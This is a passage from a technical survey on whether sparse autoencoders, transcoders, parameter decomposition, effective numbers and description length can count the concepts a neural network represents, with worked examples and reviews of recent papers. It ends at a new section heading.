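- **Time of day.** In sentences that combined a clock time with a day, 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, the largest shift was about 6 degrees, compared with at least 44 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step in the direction that separated early from late times, outside the ring, changed it by one to two hours.
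- **Uncertainty.** Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activations towards the centre of the circle, along the line for one of the two days.
- **Ordinary text.** In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the activations for each day were widely scattered. Much of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that common shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

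This is fairly strong evidence against a continuous ring of weekdays, but some of the step-like pattern came from the output scores for the day names, which are discrete tokens. Gupta and colleagues also point out that a concept with seven values is especially likely to look discrete, and they leave colour and other continuous concepts for later work.

Their results don't show whether to count one concept or seven. The seven clusters keep their order and move together when the context changes, so a list of seven unrelated concepts would leave out how they are related. But the circle may be less important to the computation than it first appeared. Gupta and colleagues cite Feucht and others (2026), who found that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with base-10 addition and that a model can represent a cycle as a circle without using the circle to compute.

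### Covering a curve with latents

Concepts that do vary continuously pose a further problem for SAEs. Suppose activations lie all around a circle of radius one. Four latents along the axes can reconstruct every point, again with an average total activity of about 1.27. But in an SAE with more latents, each latent can cover a short arc, so only one has to be active at a time. With the best possible strengths, one active latent leaves an average squared error of 0.18 if there are 4 arcs, 0.06 if there are 7, and 0.006 if there are 24. The error keeps falling as the arcs get shorter, although the network still has only one circle.

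In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked how many latents such features could absorb. A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface. They trained SAEs on a circle and found that it could take dozens of latents before the loss levelled off. They then adapted a model by Brill in which an SAE divides its m latents among features. If feature i is present on a share $p_i$ of inputs and gets $m_i$ latents, the SAE minimises

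$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(m_i), \qquad \sum_i m_i = m$$

$L_i$ is the remaining loss on inputs where feature i is present. For a feature that is either present or absent, one latent is enough. If all features are like this, the best strategy is to give one latent to each of the m most common features, so the number of features found equals m.

A manifold can benefit from extra latents. Michaud and colleagues assume that its loss falls as $m_i^{-\beta}$ and that the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the optimum, one more latent must bring the same benefit wherever it goes, which gives

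$$m_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to m. If β is smaller, the most common features take up a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary gets, and the number found grows only as $m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the most common feature would take up about a third of all latents, and making the dictionary ten times larger would increase the number of features found only fivefold.

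A single manifold may be enough to make a dictionary find far fewer features than it has latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was much smaller than α, a dictionary with 100 million latents found 3 million features. The model assumes that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature, but absorption breaks the second assumption.

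Real SAEs may not behave this way. To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two dictionaries for Gemma by how often they fire. The frequencies fell with exponents of 0.74 and 0.57, and they estimated α as roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model this exponent is 1 + α, so α would be negative, which is on the safe side of the threshold. The estimate is unreliable either way, because manifolds that absorb many latents would change how often latents fire.

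The best argument against runaway growth comes from their own experiments. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. This is probably because a latent fires when the activations reach a fixed threshold along its encoder direction. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent covers 26 degrees on either side of its direction at radius 1 and 63 degrees at radius 2, but never fires at radius 0.5. It therefore can't cover the same narrow arc at every radius. The radius, or strength, probably varies in real networks too, as in Gupta and colleagues' sentences about uncertain days.

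Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowded latents in real dictionaries. If many latents cover one curve, neighbouring latents should have almost the same direction. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, few did. In the dictionary they examined most closely, the nearest neighbours of the most crowded latents were dead, so those pairs weren't dividing a curve between them. However, this check could miss higher-dimensional manifolds. Ten thousand random directions in eight dimensions have nearest neighbours about 20 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of only 0.94. A dictionary for an image model had more near-duplicates, but these could just be copies. It is therefore still unclear whether manifolds inflate real dictionaries, but the possibility is another reason not to treat every new latent as a new concept.

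### Latents that imitate a computation

A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to imitate a step of the network's computation. In a transformer, that step is usually an MLP, the block of neurons in each layer. If the MLP turns h into MLP(h), the transcoder predicts this output as $\hat y$ from a few active latents and minimises

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - \hat y\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Each latent reads from one direction and writes to another, so it represents a small piece of computation as well as a property of the input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can also write to later layers.

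The researcher still chooses the number of latents, and a transcoder can split a single operation of the network into several latents. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) give the example of a layer that only applies a linear map. One component is enough to describe the layer, but a transcoder can use more and more latents, each handling a narrower set of inputs.

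### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting the weights themselves. The components must add up to the network's original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be simple. Braun and others introduced the approach in 2025 with attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method required a lot of computation. It also kept a fixed number of components active on each input, and the researcher had to choose that number in advance.

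Stochastic parameter decomposition, the method that Bushnaq and colleagues proposed, removes both requirements. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top$$

Each term, called a subcomponent, reads activations along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. For every input, a small trained network gives each subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between $g_c$ and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can end up anywhere between absent and full strength. Training minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

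- the difference between W and the sum of its subcomponents
- the change in the network's output caused by the random weakening
- the total importance, $\sum_c |g_c|^p$

The researcher sets only the maximum number of subcomponents, C. The random weakening discourages splitting. Suppose a network detects "blue" with one subcomponent, and we try to replace it with three copies, for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles. Only one copy counts as important on each picture. If each copy has a third of the original strength, the important one is too weak by itself. If each has full strength, the three no longer add up to the original weights, and the output is too large when the other two are also present, as they may be.

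Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose parts they mostly knew. For the network that stores five features in two dimensions, they allowed 20 subcomponents, and the method used five, which matched the five feature directions. They then inserted a matrix that passes the two dimensions through unchanged. The method found the same five subcomponents plus two for the new matrix, both active on almost every input.

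A harder case was a network with 50 neurons that approximates a ReLU of each of 100 inputs. The method split the neurons' input weights into 100 subcomponents, one per input. It split their output weights into 50 subcomponents that were active together, so the researchers treated them as a single component. The count is therefore 150 subcomponents or 101 components. The attribution-based method had found 100 components in the output weights, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of how many to keep active. But they had been unsure beforehand of the correct answer for the output weights, so this part of the test is weaker evidence than the result for the five features.

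The weight on importance also affects the count. If it is too low, several subcomponents respond to the same input. If it is too high, the single output component breaks into roughly one piece per input. Too high a weight also makes the reconstruction worse, which can help the researcher notice the problem.

### From toy networks to a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a new version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This version weakens unimportant subcomponents at random and also searches for the combination of weakenings that damages the output most. It also penalizes subcomponents that are important on many inputs, because otherwise one subcomponent can combine unrelated functions.

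The decomposition could use up to 38,912 subcomponents. It used 9,972, with about 205 important at each position in a text. In a separate comparison, the maximum ranged from half to four times that size. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of live latents in transcoders grew nearly in proportion to the dictionary size. This is the most stable count so far for a language model, but it still depends on how researchers run and score the decomposition, since the same network yielded 9,972 subcomponents in one case and at most 7,000 in the other.

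The decomposition is also far from exact. With every subcomponent at full strength, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 82 per cent of its training. This fell to 27 per cent with random weakening, and to 8 to 12 per cent with only the important subcomponents. After a 160-step search for harmful combinations, the output no longer resembled the original, so supposedly unimportant subcomponents can matter a great deal in some combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

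Many of the subcomponents correspond to recognisable concepts. One responds to the word "it", and another to coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "or". But two of the most active are important at 97 per cent or more of positions, and together they direct attention to recent tokens. Although they are part of the computation, they don't represent a property that some texts have and others lack, so the number of subcomponents is not the number of concepts. The subcomponent count also leaves out the matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations back into token scores, which the researchers did not decompose.

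### Which latents the weights act on

We can also keep an SAE's latents and check them against the network's weights. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiplied each latent's direction by the matrix that turns activations into token scores to find which tokens the latent makes more likely. A latent passed if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens.

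On average across layers, 24.0 per cent of latents passed in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none passed in the early layers, but more than half did in the last. Liu and Deng also compared the embeddings of input tokens with the directions that latents read. In Llama, pass rates on this test were high in the early layers and almost zero later. Llama's early latents mostly recognise input tokens, and its late ones mostly predict output tokens.

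These percentages depend heavily on the pass marks. Liu and Deng set each of the three marks at the median for one layer, so half of that layer's latents pass each criterion. If the criteria were independent, 12.5 per cent would pass all three. With looser marks, the average for both Gemma models rises to about 50 per cent, and with stricter ones it falls to about 10 per cent. A language model's judgments agreed well with the classification, but this check included only latents that passed all three criteria or failed all three, so it didn't cover borderline cases.

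The evidence that the passing latents affect the output is stronger. Liu and Deng removed 100 of them per layer and, for comparison, similar-sized latents that had failed. The score of a latent's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1 for the passing latents, depending on the layer, and by 0.02 to 0.13 for the failed ones.

The network may still use a latent that fails this test. Some latents influence which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, and removing them changed attention far more than removing matched latents did. So we can't conclude that the network uses only a quarter of the latents. We also can't estimate how many latents would pass in a large dictionary by multiplying its size by the pass rate from a small one, because feature splitting may change that rate.

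### Counting the concepts a network uses

When counting the concepts a network uses, the best unit is probably a variable that later computation uses, however many dimensions it occupies. The number of values each variable can take should be counted separately. This avoids counting each segment of a curve as a new concept, and it excludes information that a probe can decode but the network doesn't use.

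Subcomponents of the weights can provide evidence that the network uses a concept, but they need grouping before we can count them as concepts. If two layers both read "blue", there are two subcomponents but only one concept. Grouping subcomponents by the part of the activation space they read would remove this double counting. Excluding those that only move information around would remove cases like the pair that attends to recent tokens.

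For example, a network could add two days of the week by rotating the whole plane, which would take two subcomponents, both active for every day. It would then be using one variable with seven values. Alternatively, it could have a separate rule for each day, with seven subcomponents that are each active for only one day. In that case, the days would be seven separate concepts in its computation, even if their activations still formed a circle.

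## Can an effective number or a description length replace the raw count?

A raw count gives a latent that fires on one token in a billion the same weight as one that fires in every sentence, so rare latents can make up most of a large total. An effective number reduces their influence by weighting each latent by its share of use. A description length adds the bits needed to state the dictionary to the bits needed to encode the data with it, so each extra latent increases the first part of the sum.

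An effective number and a description length are both more informative than a raw count for comparing dictionaries under fixed conditions, but neither measures how many concepts a network has. For the coloured shapes, the effective number is still six or nine, depending on which list we start from. The shortest description can use nine, six or even five items, depending on the code.

### Weighting items by use

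Suppose that item i accounts for a share $p_i$ of all use, so that the shares add up to one. "Use" could mean how often a latent fires or its total activity. The effective number of order q is

$$N_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

If all items have equal shares, $N_q$ is the number of items for every q. If the shares are unequal, a larger q gives less weight to rare items. At q = 0, every item in use counts once, so $N_q$ is the raw count. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but as q approaches 1, $N_q$ tends to $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$, the exponential of the entropy. At q = 2, $N_q$ is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, the participation ratio. As q grows without limit, $N_q$ tends to one divided by the largest share. Ecologists call these quantities Hill numbers and use them to compare how many species live in different habitats.

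The table gives two examples. The first has four items with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The second is an invented dictionary in which 1,000 common latents account for 90 per cent of the activity and a million rare latents account for the other 10 per cent. Within each group, all latents have equal shares.

| Order q | Name | Four items | Invented dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Raw count | 4 | 1,001,000 |
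| 1 | Exponential of the entropy | 2.56 | about 2,760 |
| 2 | Participation ratio | 1.92 | about 1,230 |
| Infinity | One over the largest share | 1.43 | about 1,110 |

Removing all the rare latents would reduce the raw count by a factor of a thousand, but the participation ratio by less than a fifth. Choosing q therefore means deciding how much rare items should matter, and the activations don't determine that choice.

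An effective number also only partly protects against feature splitting. If an SAE replaces a latent of share $p$ with two of share $p/2$, the entropy-based number rises by a factor of $2^p$. In the four-item example, splitting a rare item raises it from 2.56 to 2.74, but splitting the common item raises it to 4.16. If the SAE splits every latent in half, every effective number doubles, just as the raw count does.

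An effective number also may not level off as the dictionary grows. Templeton and colleagues thought Zipf's law might explain which concepts get latents. If the shares follow that law, going from one million latents to ten million raises the entropy-based number from about 11,000 to about 40,000, but the participation ratio only from about 126 to about 169.

We can also calculate the shares separately for each input to estimate k, the number of active features, instead of the size of the inventory. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) divided the summed strengths of each input's active items by the largest strength, which gives the effective number with q at infinity. On synthetic activations, this was close to the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off, whereas counting the non-zero strengths overestimated it. By a related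 measure, BERT, a family of small language models, had the fewest active features in its first and last layers.

An effective number can't settle how many concepts the coloured shapes contain. If all nine pictures are equally common, the six simple latents have equal shares, and so do the nine compound latents. Every effective number is therefore 6 for one dictionary and 9 for the other. Weighting by use helps when some items are rarer than others, but it doesn't determine what the items should be.

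### Entropy applied to the latents of an SAE

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) proposed using the entropy-based number to measure superposition. They train an SAE on a layer, add up each latent's activity over many inputs, and divide by the total for all latents to get its share. The exponential of the entropy of these shares is F, the number of "effective features", and they use F/n to measure how heavily the layer relies on superposition. They choose entropy partly because it is continuous and largest when all shares are equal. The other effective numbers with q above zero also have those properties, so the main argument for q = 1 is its link with the length of an optimal code.

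They interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, which is hard to accept literally. Four independently varying features with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an F of only 2.56, but they need four perpendicular directions if linear readouts are to avoid interference. Entropy measures the average code length for naming one item at a time from a list, while a layer often carries several features at once. F is better understood as an index of diversity. It also differs from the packing degree of Shi and colleagues, which counts only features that a decoder can recover within a set tolerance.

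To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks that squeezed 20 features through five neurons and differed in how rare the features were. They calculated a reference value for each network from its weights, then trained an SAE with 40 latents on its activations and calculated F/n from the latents. The two sets of values correlated at 0.94, whereas an older measure that uses only the sizes of the weights failed when applied to the SAE. The measure therefore ranks toy networks well, but the correlation doesn't show that its absolute values are right, and the reference was itself a measure of superposition.

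They also tested whether F settles as the dictionary grows. The network had 64 hidden neurons and learned three tasks, each of which involved deciding whether the number of ones among four particular bits was odd or even. With a sparsity penalty of at least 0.1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the layer's width. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising, which they attribute to feature splitting, and with a penalty of 10, the SAE suppressed the features altogether. The plateau is encouraging, but it appears only if the penalty is suitable. Knowing that the task was simple helped them identify suitable penalties, but nobody has comparable knowledge for a language model.

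Several of their findings would be hard to see in a raw count:

- **Dropout.** Switching off random neurons during training lowered F by up to half. The researchers suggest that each feature then needs several neurons as a safeguard, which leaves room for fewer features.
- **Grokking.** A network learning addition modulo 53 first memorised its examples and later generalised suddenly. F fell sharply at that point, as one might expect if a compact rule replaced many memorised cases.
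- **Adversarial training.** Training on deliberately altered images raised F up to twofold when the task had two classes and lowered it by up to 60 per cent when it had ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain effective features, which counts against the simple idea that robust networks always use less superposition.

Bereska and colleagues call these findings preliminary and recommend comparing networks measured with identical settings instead of treating F as a literal count. Their result for Pythia-70M supports this caution. For one layer, the text gives F as 5,600, but a figure caption gives a peak of 10,000. Both values are far below the 21,000 latents (of 32,768) that were active in that layer and far above its 512 dimensions.

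The best evidence for reading an effective number as an absolute count comes from small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. The estimate was about 12 effective features for reversal and about 10 for sorting, and performance got worse when the researchers compressed the layer below those widths. However, these networks showed no superposition, so they had about as many features as dimensions, and the test couldn't distinguish a count of features from a measure of dimension.

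### The dimension of the activations

The linear dimension of a layer's activations is the number of perpendicular directions along which they vary. Researchers often use an effective version, which applies the participation ratio to the share of variance along each direction. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set of activations, even if that set is curved. A circle has a linear dimension of two but an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle locates any point on it.

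Neither kind of dimension counts concepts, as the following examples show. The feature directions are perpendicular in every example except the last, which uses the layer from the discussion of capacity.

| Activations | Features | Linear dimension | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours plus three forms, fixed strengths | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Three colours plus three forms, varying strengths | 6 | 6 | 2 |
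| Nine compounds with unrelated directions, fixed strengths | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| A continuous circle | 1 variable | 2 | 1 |
| A million features, 64 active, varying strengths | 1,000,000 | at most 4,096 | 64 |

If the strengths are fixed, the nine pictures give nine isolated points, so the intrinsic dimension is zero. If the strengths vary freely, the intrinsic dimension equals k, the number of features active at once. It does not measure how many different features are active across all inputs.

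The linear dimension can't exceed the width of the layer, so it can't show when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Bereska and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried to use eigenvalues to find latents that always occur together. They also point out that F in Pythia-70M rises in the early layers and then falls, much as intrinsic dimension does in other networks. But the two curves can have the same shape even if F and intrinsic dimension measure very different things.

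### Bits for the dictionary and bits for the data

Minimum description length (MDL) starts from a communication problem. A sender has to transmit a layer's activations to a receiver, within some tolerated error. She first sends a dictionary D, and then, for each input, the active latents and their strengths. The total cost is

$$L(D) + \sum_x L(x \mid D)$$

A larger dictionary takes more bits to send but may shorten the message for each input. The MDL principle is to choose the dictionary that minimizes the total number of bits. This seems to provide the stopping point that reconstruction error lacks, since a latent is worth adding only if it saves more bits than it takes to describe.

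Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this principle to SAEs. If k of m latents are active and each strength takes B bits, then one input costs at most about

$$k\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

bits, because naming one latent out of m takes $\log_2 m$ bits. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 active at a time and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly at 7 bits each would take 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary with an item for every possible text of 128 tokens would need only one active item, but naming that item would take 1,999 bits, for a total of about 2,006. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, which is what one gets by multiplying the two terms instead of adding them.) The SAE is the cheapest of the three in either case.

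They acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, since the SAE loses 7 per cent of the variance and the other two codes lose nothing. However, if the direct code may also lose 7 per cent, an ideal code needs only $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1/0.07)$, or about 1.92, bits per dimension, even in the hardest case, where all 768 dimensions vary equally and follow a bell curve. That is about 1,470 bits per token, nearly as few as the SAE needs. The SAE's figure could also fall by about 300 bits, because the formula includes bits for the order in which the message lists the active latents, which the receiver doesn't need. So a short description isn't strong evidence that the latents are features, unless the comparison includes good codes that don't use a sparse dictionary.

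### Which dictionary size does it choose?

The GPT-2 calculation was only an illustration. Ayonrinde and colleagues used MDL to select a dictionary in one experiment, on MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digit images) rather than on a language model. They trained SAEs of many sizes with the same reconstruction error, rounded the strengths to about 5 bits, and compared the description lengths.

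In narrow dictionaries with many active latents, the latents were small fragments of digits, and most of the description length came from encoding their strengths. In wide dictionaries with few active latents, the latents looked like whole digits from the dataset, and specifying which ones were active took many bits. The shortest description came from a dictionary between these extremes, whose latents resembled pen strokes that several digits could share. The researchers plot the sizes they tried and describe the latents in the chosen dictionary, but they don't present its size as the number of concepts in handwriting. They noticed that description length started to rise at about the dictionary size where latents began to die, but they didn't test this systematically.

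The totals in *Interpretability as Compression* leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary. The forum version explains that the sender transmits the dictionary only once, so with enough data it adds a negligible number of bits per input. In the GPT-2 example, 25,000 directions of 768 numbers at 7 bits each take about 134 million bits. That adds 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens, but about 1,340 over 100,000 tokens, which is nearly as many as encoding the activations takes.

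Without that term, the size of the dictionary affects the description length only through $\log_2 m$. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary adds one bit for each active latent, so it shortens the total description if 62 active latents can then replace the original 65.

A rough calculation suggests that this rule would call for a larger dictionary than any yet tried on GPT-4. According to Gao and colleagues' formula for the reconstruction error, a dictionary with 32 million latents and about 104 active would be as accurate as one with 16 million latents and 128 active. At 7 bits per strength, the larger dictionary would shorten the description of each token from about 3,960 bits to about 3,320. Including the dictionary in the description would not change the result if there is enough data. With 10,000 dimensions (an invented figure), the extra 16 million directions would take about 1.1 trillion bits.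 The savings would offset this after about 1.8 billion tokens, far fewer than Gao and colleagues used to train their largest dictionary.

### Splitting and the choice of code

Ayonrinde and colleagues hoped that MDL would discourage needless splitting. They consider two on-off features, A and B, that sometimes occur together. One dictionary has a latent for each feature, while another has three latents that never fire together, for "A only", "B only" and "both". As with the coloured shapes, a sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, but that dictionary can have a greater description length if the code treats each latent separately.

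Suppose features A and B each occur on 10 per cent of inputs. If they are independent, encoding two latents takes 0.938 bits per input and encoding three takes 0.954, so the split is worse under MDL. If they occur together on 8 per cent of inputs, two latents still take 0.938 bits, but three take only 0.685, so the split is better.

This preference depends on encoding each latent separately. A code that accounts for how often A and B occur together would need 0.680 bits in the correlated case with either dictionary, because both dictionaries distinguish the same four situations. Ayonrinde and colleagues encode latents separately so that people can understand each one without checking the others, a requirement they call independent additivity. That is a sensible requirement for an explanation, but it is for the reader's convenience and doesn't show that the network treats A and B as separate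 concepts.

The description length also depends on the code when one concept implies another. If half of all inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird, encoding separate latents for "bird" and "animal other than a bird" takes 1.62 bits per input. A code that first records whether there is an animal and, if so, whether it is a bird takes 1.5. This code keeps the general concept "animal", whereas an ordinary sparsity penalty would encourage an SAE to absorb that concept into its narrower latents.

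### The bits for nine coloured shapes

The coloured shapes are simple enough that we can compare the codes in full. Suppose the layer has 10 dimensions, each number in the dictionary takes 8 bits, all nine pictures are equally likely, and all strengths are fixed. Each dictionary item then takes 80 bits.

The dictionary of nine compounds takes 720 bits, and naming one compound for each picture takes another $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. The dictionary of six simple concepts takes 480 bits. If the code allows any two of the six to occur together, there are 15 possible pairs, and naming one pair for each picture takes $\log_2 15 \approx 3.91$ bits. The six-concept dictionary is 240 bits shorter, but its code uses 0.74 more bits per picture, so the nine-compound code is shorter in total after about 326 pictures.

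The code wastes bits by reserving names for pairs such as "red and green", which never occur. If the code uses the rule that every picture has one colour and one form, only nine pairs remain, and the six-item dictionary also needs 3.17 bits per picture. That dictionary then gives the shorter total description at every sample size, ignoring the fixed number of bits needed to state the rule.

A shorter dictionary is still possible in the additive network. It can contain one vector for a red circle, as the default, and four for the changes from red to green, red to blue, circle to square, and circle to triangle. These five vectors rebuild all nine activations exactly.

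| Dictionary and code | Dictionary, bits | Bits per picture | Total for 100 pictures | Total for 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine compounds | 720 | 3.17 | 1,037 | 3,890 |
| Six simple concepts, any pair allowed | 480 | 3.91 | 871 | 4,387 |
| Six simple concepts, one colour and one form | 480 | 3.17 | 797 | 3,650 |
| A default and four changes | 400 | 3.17 | 717 | 3,570 |

The shortest of these descriptions has no item for "red" or "circle", although the network represents both as clearly as "blue". An SAE could learn something similar by storing the default in its decoder's bias. If the strengths of the colours and forms varied independently, a fixed default would no longer work, and the code would again need all six directions. Varying strengths also helped identify the six concepts in Peng and colleagues' theory.

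The crossover at 326 pictures also depends on the width of the layer and the precision of the numbers. With 4 bits per number it comes after about 163 pictures, and with 8 bits per number in a layer of 4,096 dimensions it comes after about 133,000. The network's concepts are the same in all these cases, so a concept count based on description length depends on the choice of code, precision and sample size.

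### Charging for items and choosing larger units

Later work has changed both what adds to the code length and what counts as an item. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) adds a penalty that discourages a dictionary from using many different items. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, this penalty concentrated use on fewer items than an ordinary sparsity penalty did, which the paper takes as a sign of a shorter description. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets the term as a penalty for introducing a new primitive. For each item, the penalty equals the item's greatest strength on any input, so using the item again at the same strength adds nothing.

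For the coloured shapes, this behaves much like the bit count. If every direction has length one and the six simple directions are perpendicular, the penalty on the items is 6 for the simple set and about 12.7 for the compounds. The ordinary sparsity penalty is still lower for the compounds, by 0.59λ on every picture, so their combined penalty becomes lower after about 11.5/λ pictures. Adding a penalty for each item therefore delays the switch to the nine compounds but doesn't prevent it.

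Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, let each dictionary item be a block of several directions instead of a single direction. Their description length counts the bits needed to name the active blocks, give the position within each one, record the remaining error, and describe the dictionary, whose bits are spread over all the data. Naming blocks takes fewer bits than naming their directions individually. If 8 of 8,192 blocks are active and each has four directions, naming the blocks takes about 89 bits, while naming the same 32 directions out of 32,768 would take about 362.

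They set the tolerated error by checking how much they could degrade the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, before performance on other tasks suffered. Image classification still worked well with 80 per cent of the variance, but depth estimation needed about 90 per cent. This is more principled than picking an arbitrary tolerance, but it makes the best description depend on the task.

At both levels of error, blocks of two to four dimensions gave shorter descriptions than single directions. Even when Fel and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block used only about three. They measured this with the stable rank, the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. The stable rank is therefore another effective number, with q at infinity.

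Blocks can reduce the number of items considerably. In the older vision model InceptionV1, different neurons respond to curves at different angles, and SAEs find even more latents for narrow ranges of angle. Fel and colleagues found one block that responded to curves at every angle, with the position within the block giving the angle. This is good evidence that description length can help choose the size of a unit, and it supports counting such a family as one variable. This result doesn't determine how many units the network has, because Fel and colleagues chose the number of blocks in each dictionary before comparing block sizes.

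### What the invariance theorem repairs

A well-known result limits how much the choice of language can matter. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data x, written $K_U(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a computer U print x. In the 1960s, Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently showed that for any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for all x,

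$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \leq c$$

A universal computer U can run any program written for another computer V if we put an interpreter for V in front of the program. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on the data, so it adds only a constant to the program's length.

This fixes one problem with the coloured shapes. The code that allowed any pair of simple concepts wasted 0.74 bits on every picture. In a universal language, a program can encode the rule "one colour and one form" once and avoid this waste. With enough pictures, the shortest program in any universal language therefore needs about 3.17 bits per picture.

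But the theorem doesn't help us choose between dictionaries of nine, six and five items. Their description lengths differ by only 80 to 320 bits, and an interpreter can easily be longer than that. A language with short names for the nine compound directions could therefore reverse the ranking. More data doesn't help, because once the codes need the same number of bits per picture, the difference between the dictionaries stays fixed, as does the length of the interpreter.

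The theorem also applies only to finite data, so researchers must first decide how precisely to round the activations. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use restricted codes such as $k(B + \log_2 m)$, which are not universal languages. The difference in length between two restricted codes can grow with every input, as it did for the two six-item codes.

Finally, the theorem compares the lengths of programs, not the number of concepts in them. A program could store the six simple directions and define each of the nine compounds as a sum of two of them. This program would be only slightly longer than one that used the six directions alone, but we could count six, nine or fifteen concepts in it.

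## Can the counts of two networks be compared?

Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million live latents, and Gao and colleagues' largest for GPT-4 has about 15 million. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 represents more features, because Sonnet's dictionary would have had about 31 million live latents if its share of dead ones had been as small as in GPT-4's.

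Researchers have had more success with the narrower question of whether a particular latent for one network has a counterpart in another. Even that answer depends a good deal on how they train the dictionaries.

### What moves the count besides the network

Changing the dictionary size and sparsity level can change a count even when the network and the quality of the reconstruction stay the same. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that, by allowing fewer latents to be active at a time, a researcher could double GPT-4's count without describing GPT-4 any more accurately.

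The comparison also depends on which layers are chosen, since counts differ even between layers of a single network. If the two networks differ in depth, layer 12 can be near the end of one and in the middle of the other.

The scale of the activations also affects the count. Suppose a feature of strength s has its own latent, whose direction has length one. The SAE minimises (s − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's activation and λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. This gives z = s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the latent stays at zero for any feature weaker than 0.2. If a second network represents the same features with activations ten times larger, a feature of strength 0.1 in the first network has strength 1 in the second, where it gets a latent. The second network would seem to have more features only because its activations are larger. Rescaling both sets of activations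 to the same average length removes this effect, and SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active largely avoid it.

The text used to train a dictionary also limits what the dictionary can contain. If only one of two networks can process Chinese, dictionaries trained on English text will miss most of that difference.

Finally, the dictionaries should reconstruct the two networks' activations equally well, but this can be measured in several ways. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a separate SAE for each of four language models with about a billion parameters. Gemma 3's SAE explained more of the variance than Qwen3's (86.8 per cent compared with 83.8), but replacing the real activations with the reconstructions changed Gemma's predictions more than Qwen's. Adjusting the two dictionaries to explain the same share of the variance would therefore not have given them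 the same effect on the models' behaviour.

The following invented example shows how much the reconstruction target can matter. Suppose that for two networks, A and B, with 64 latents active on each input, the shares of variance left unexplained by a dictionary of several thousand latents or more are

$$L_A(m) = 2\,m^{-1/4}, \qquad L_B(m) = 30\,m^{-1/2}$$

| Variance to explain | Latents needed for A | Latents needed for B |
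|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10,000 | 22,500 |
| 86.7% | 50,625 | 50,625 |
| 90% | 160,000 | 90,000 |

B seems to have more than twice as many features as A at the 80 per cent target, but A seems to have nearly twice as many as B at 90 per cent. Curves like these could arise if a few common features account for most of A's activations and many rare ones account for the rest, while B uses its features more evenly. Neither target is the correct one, so a researcher who reports only one row of this table is in effect choosing which network appears to have more features.

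### Matching latents by when they fire

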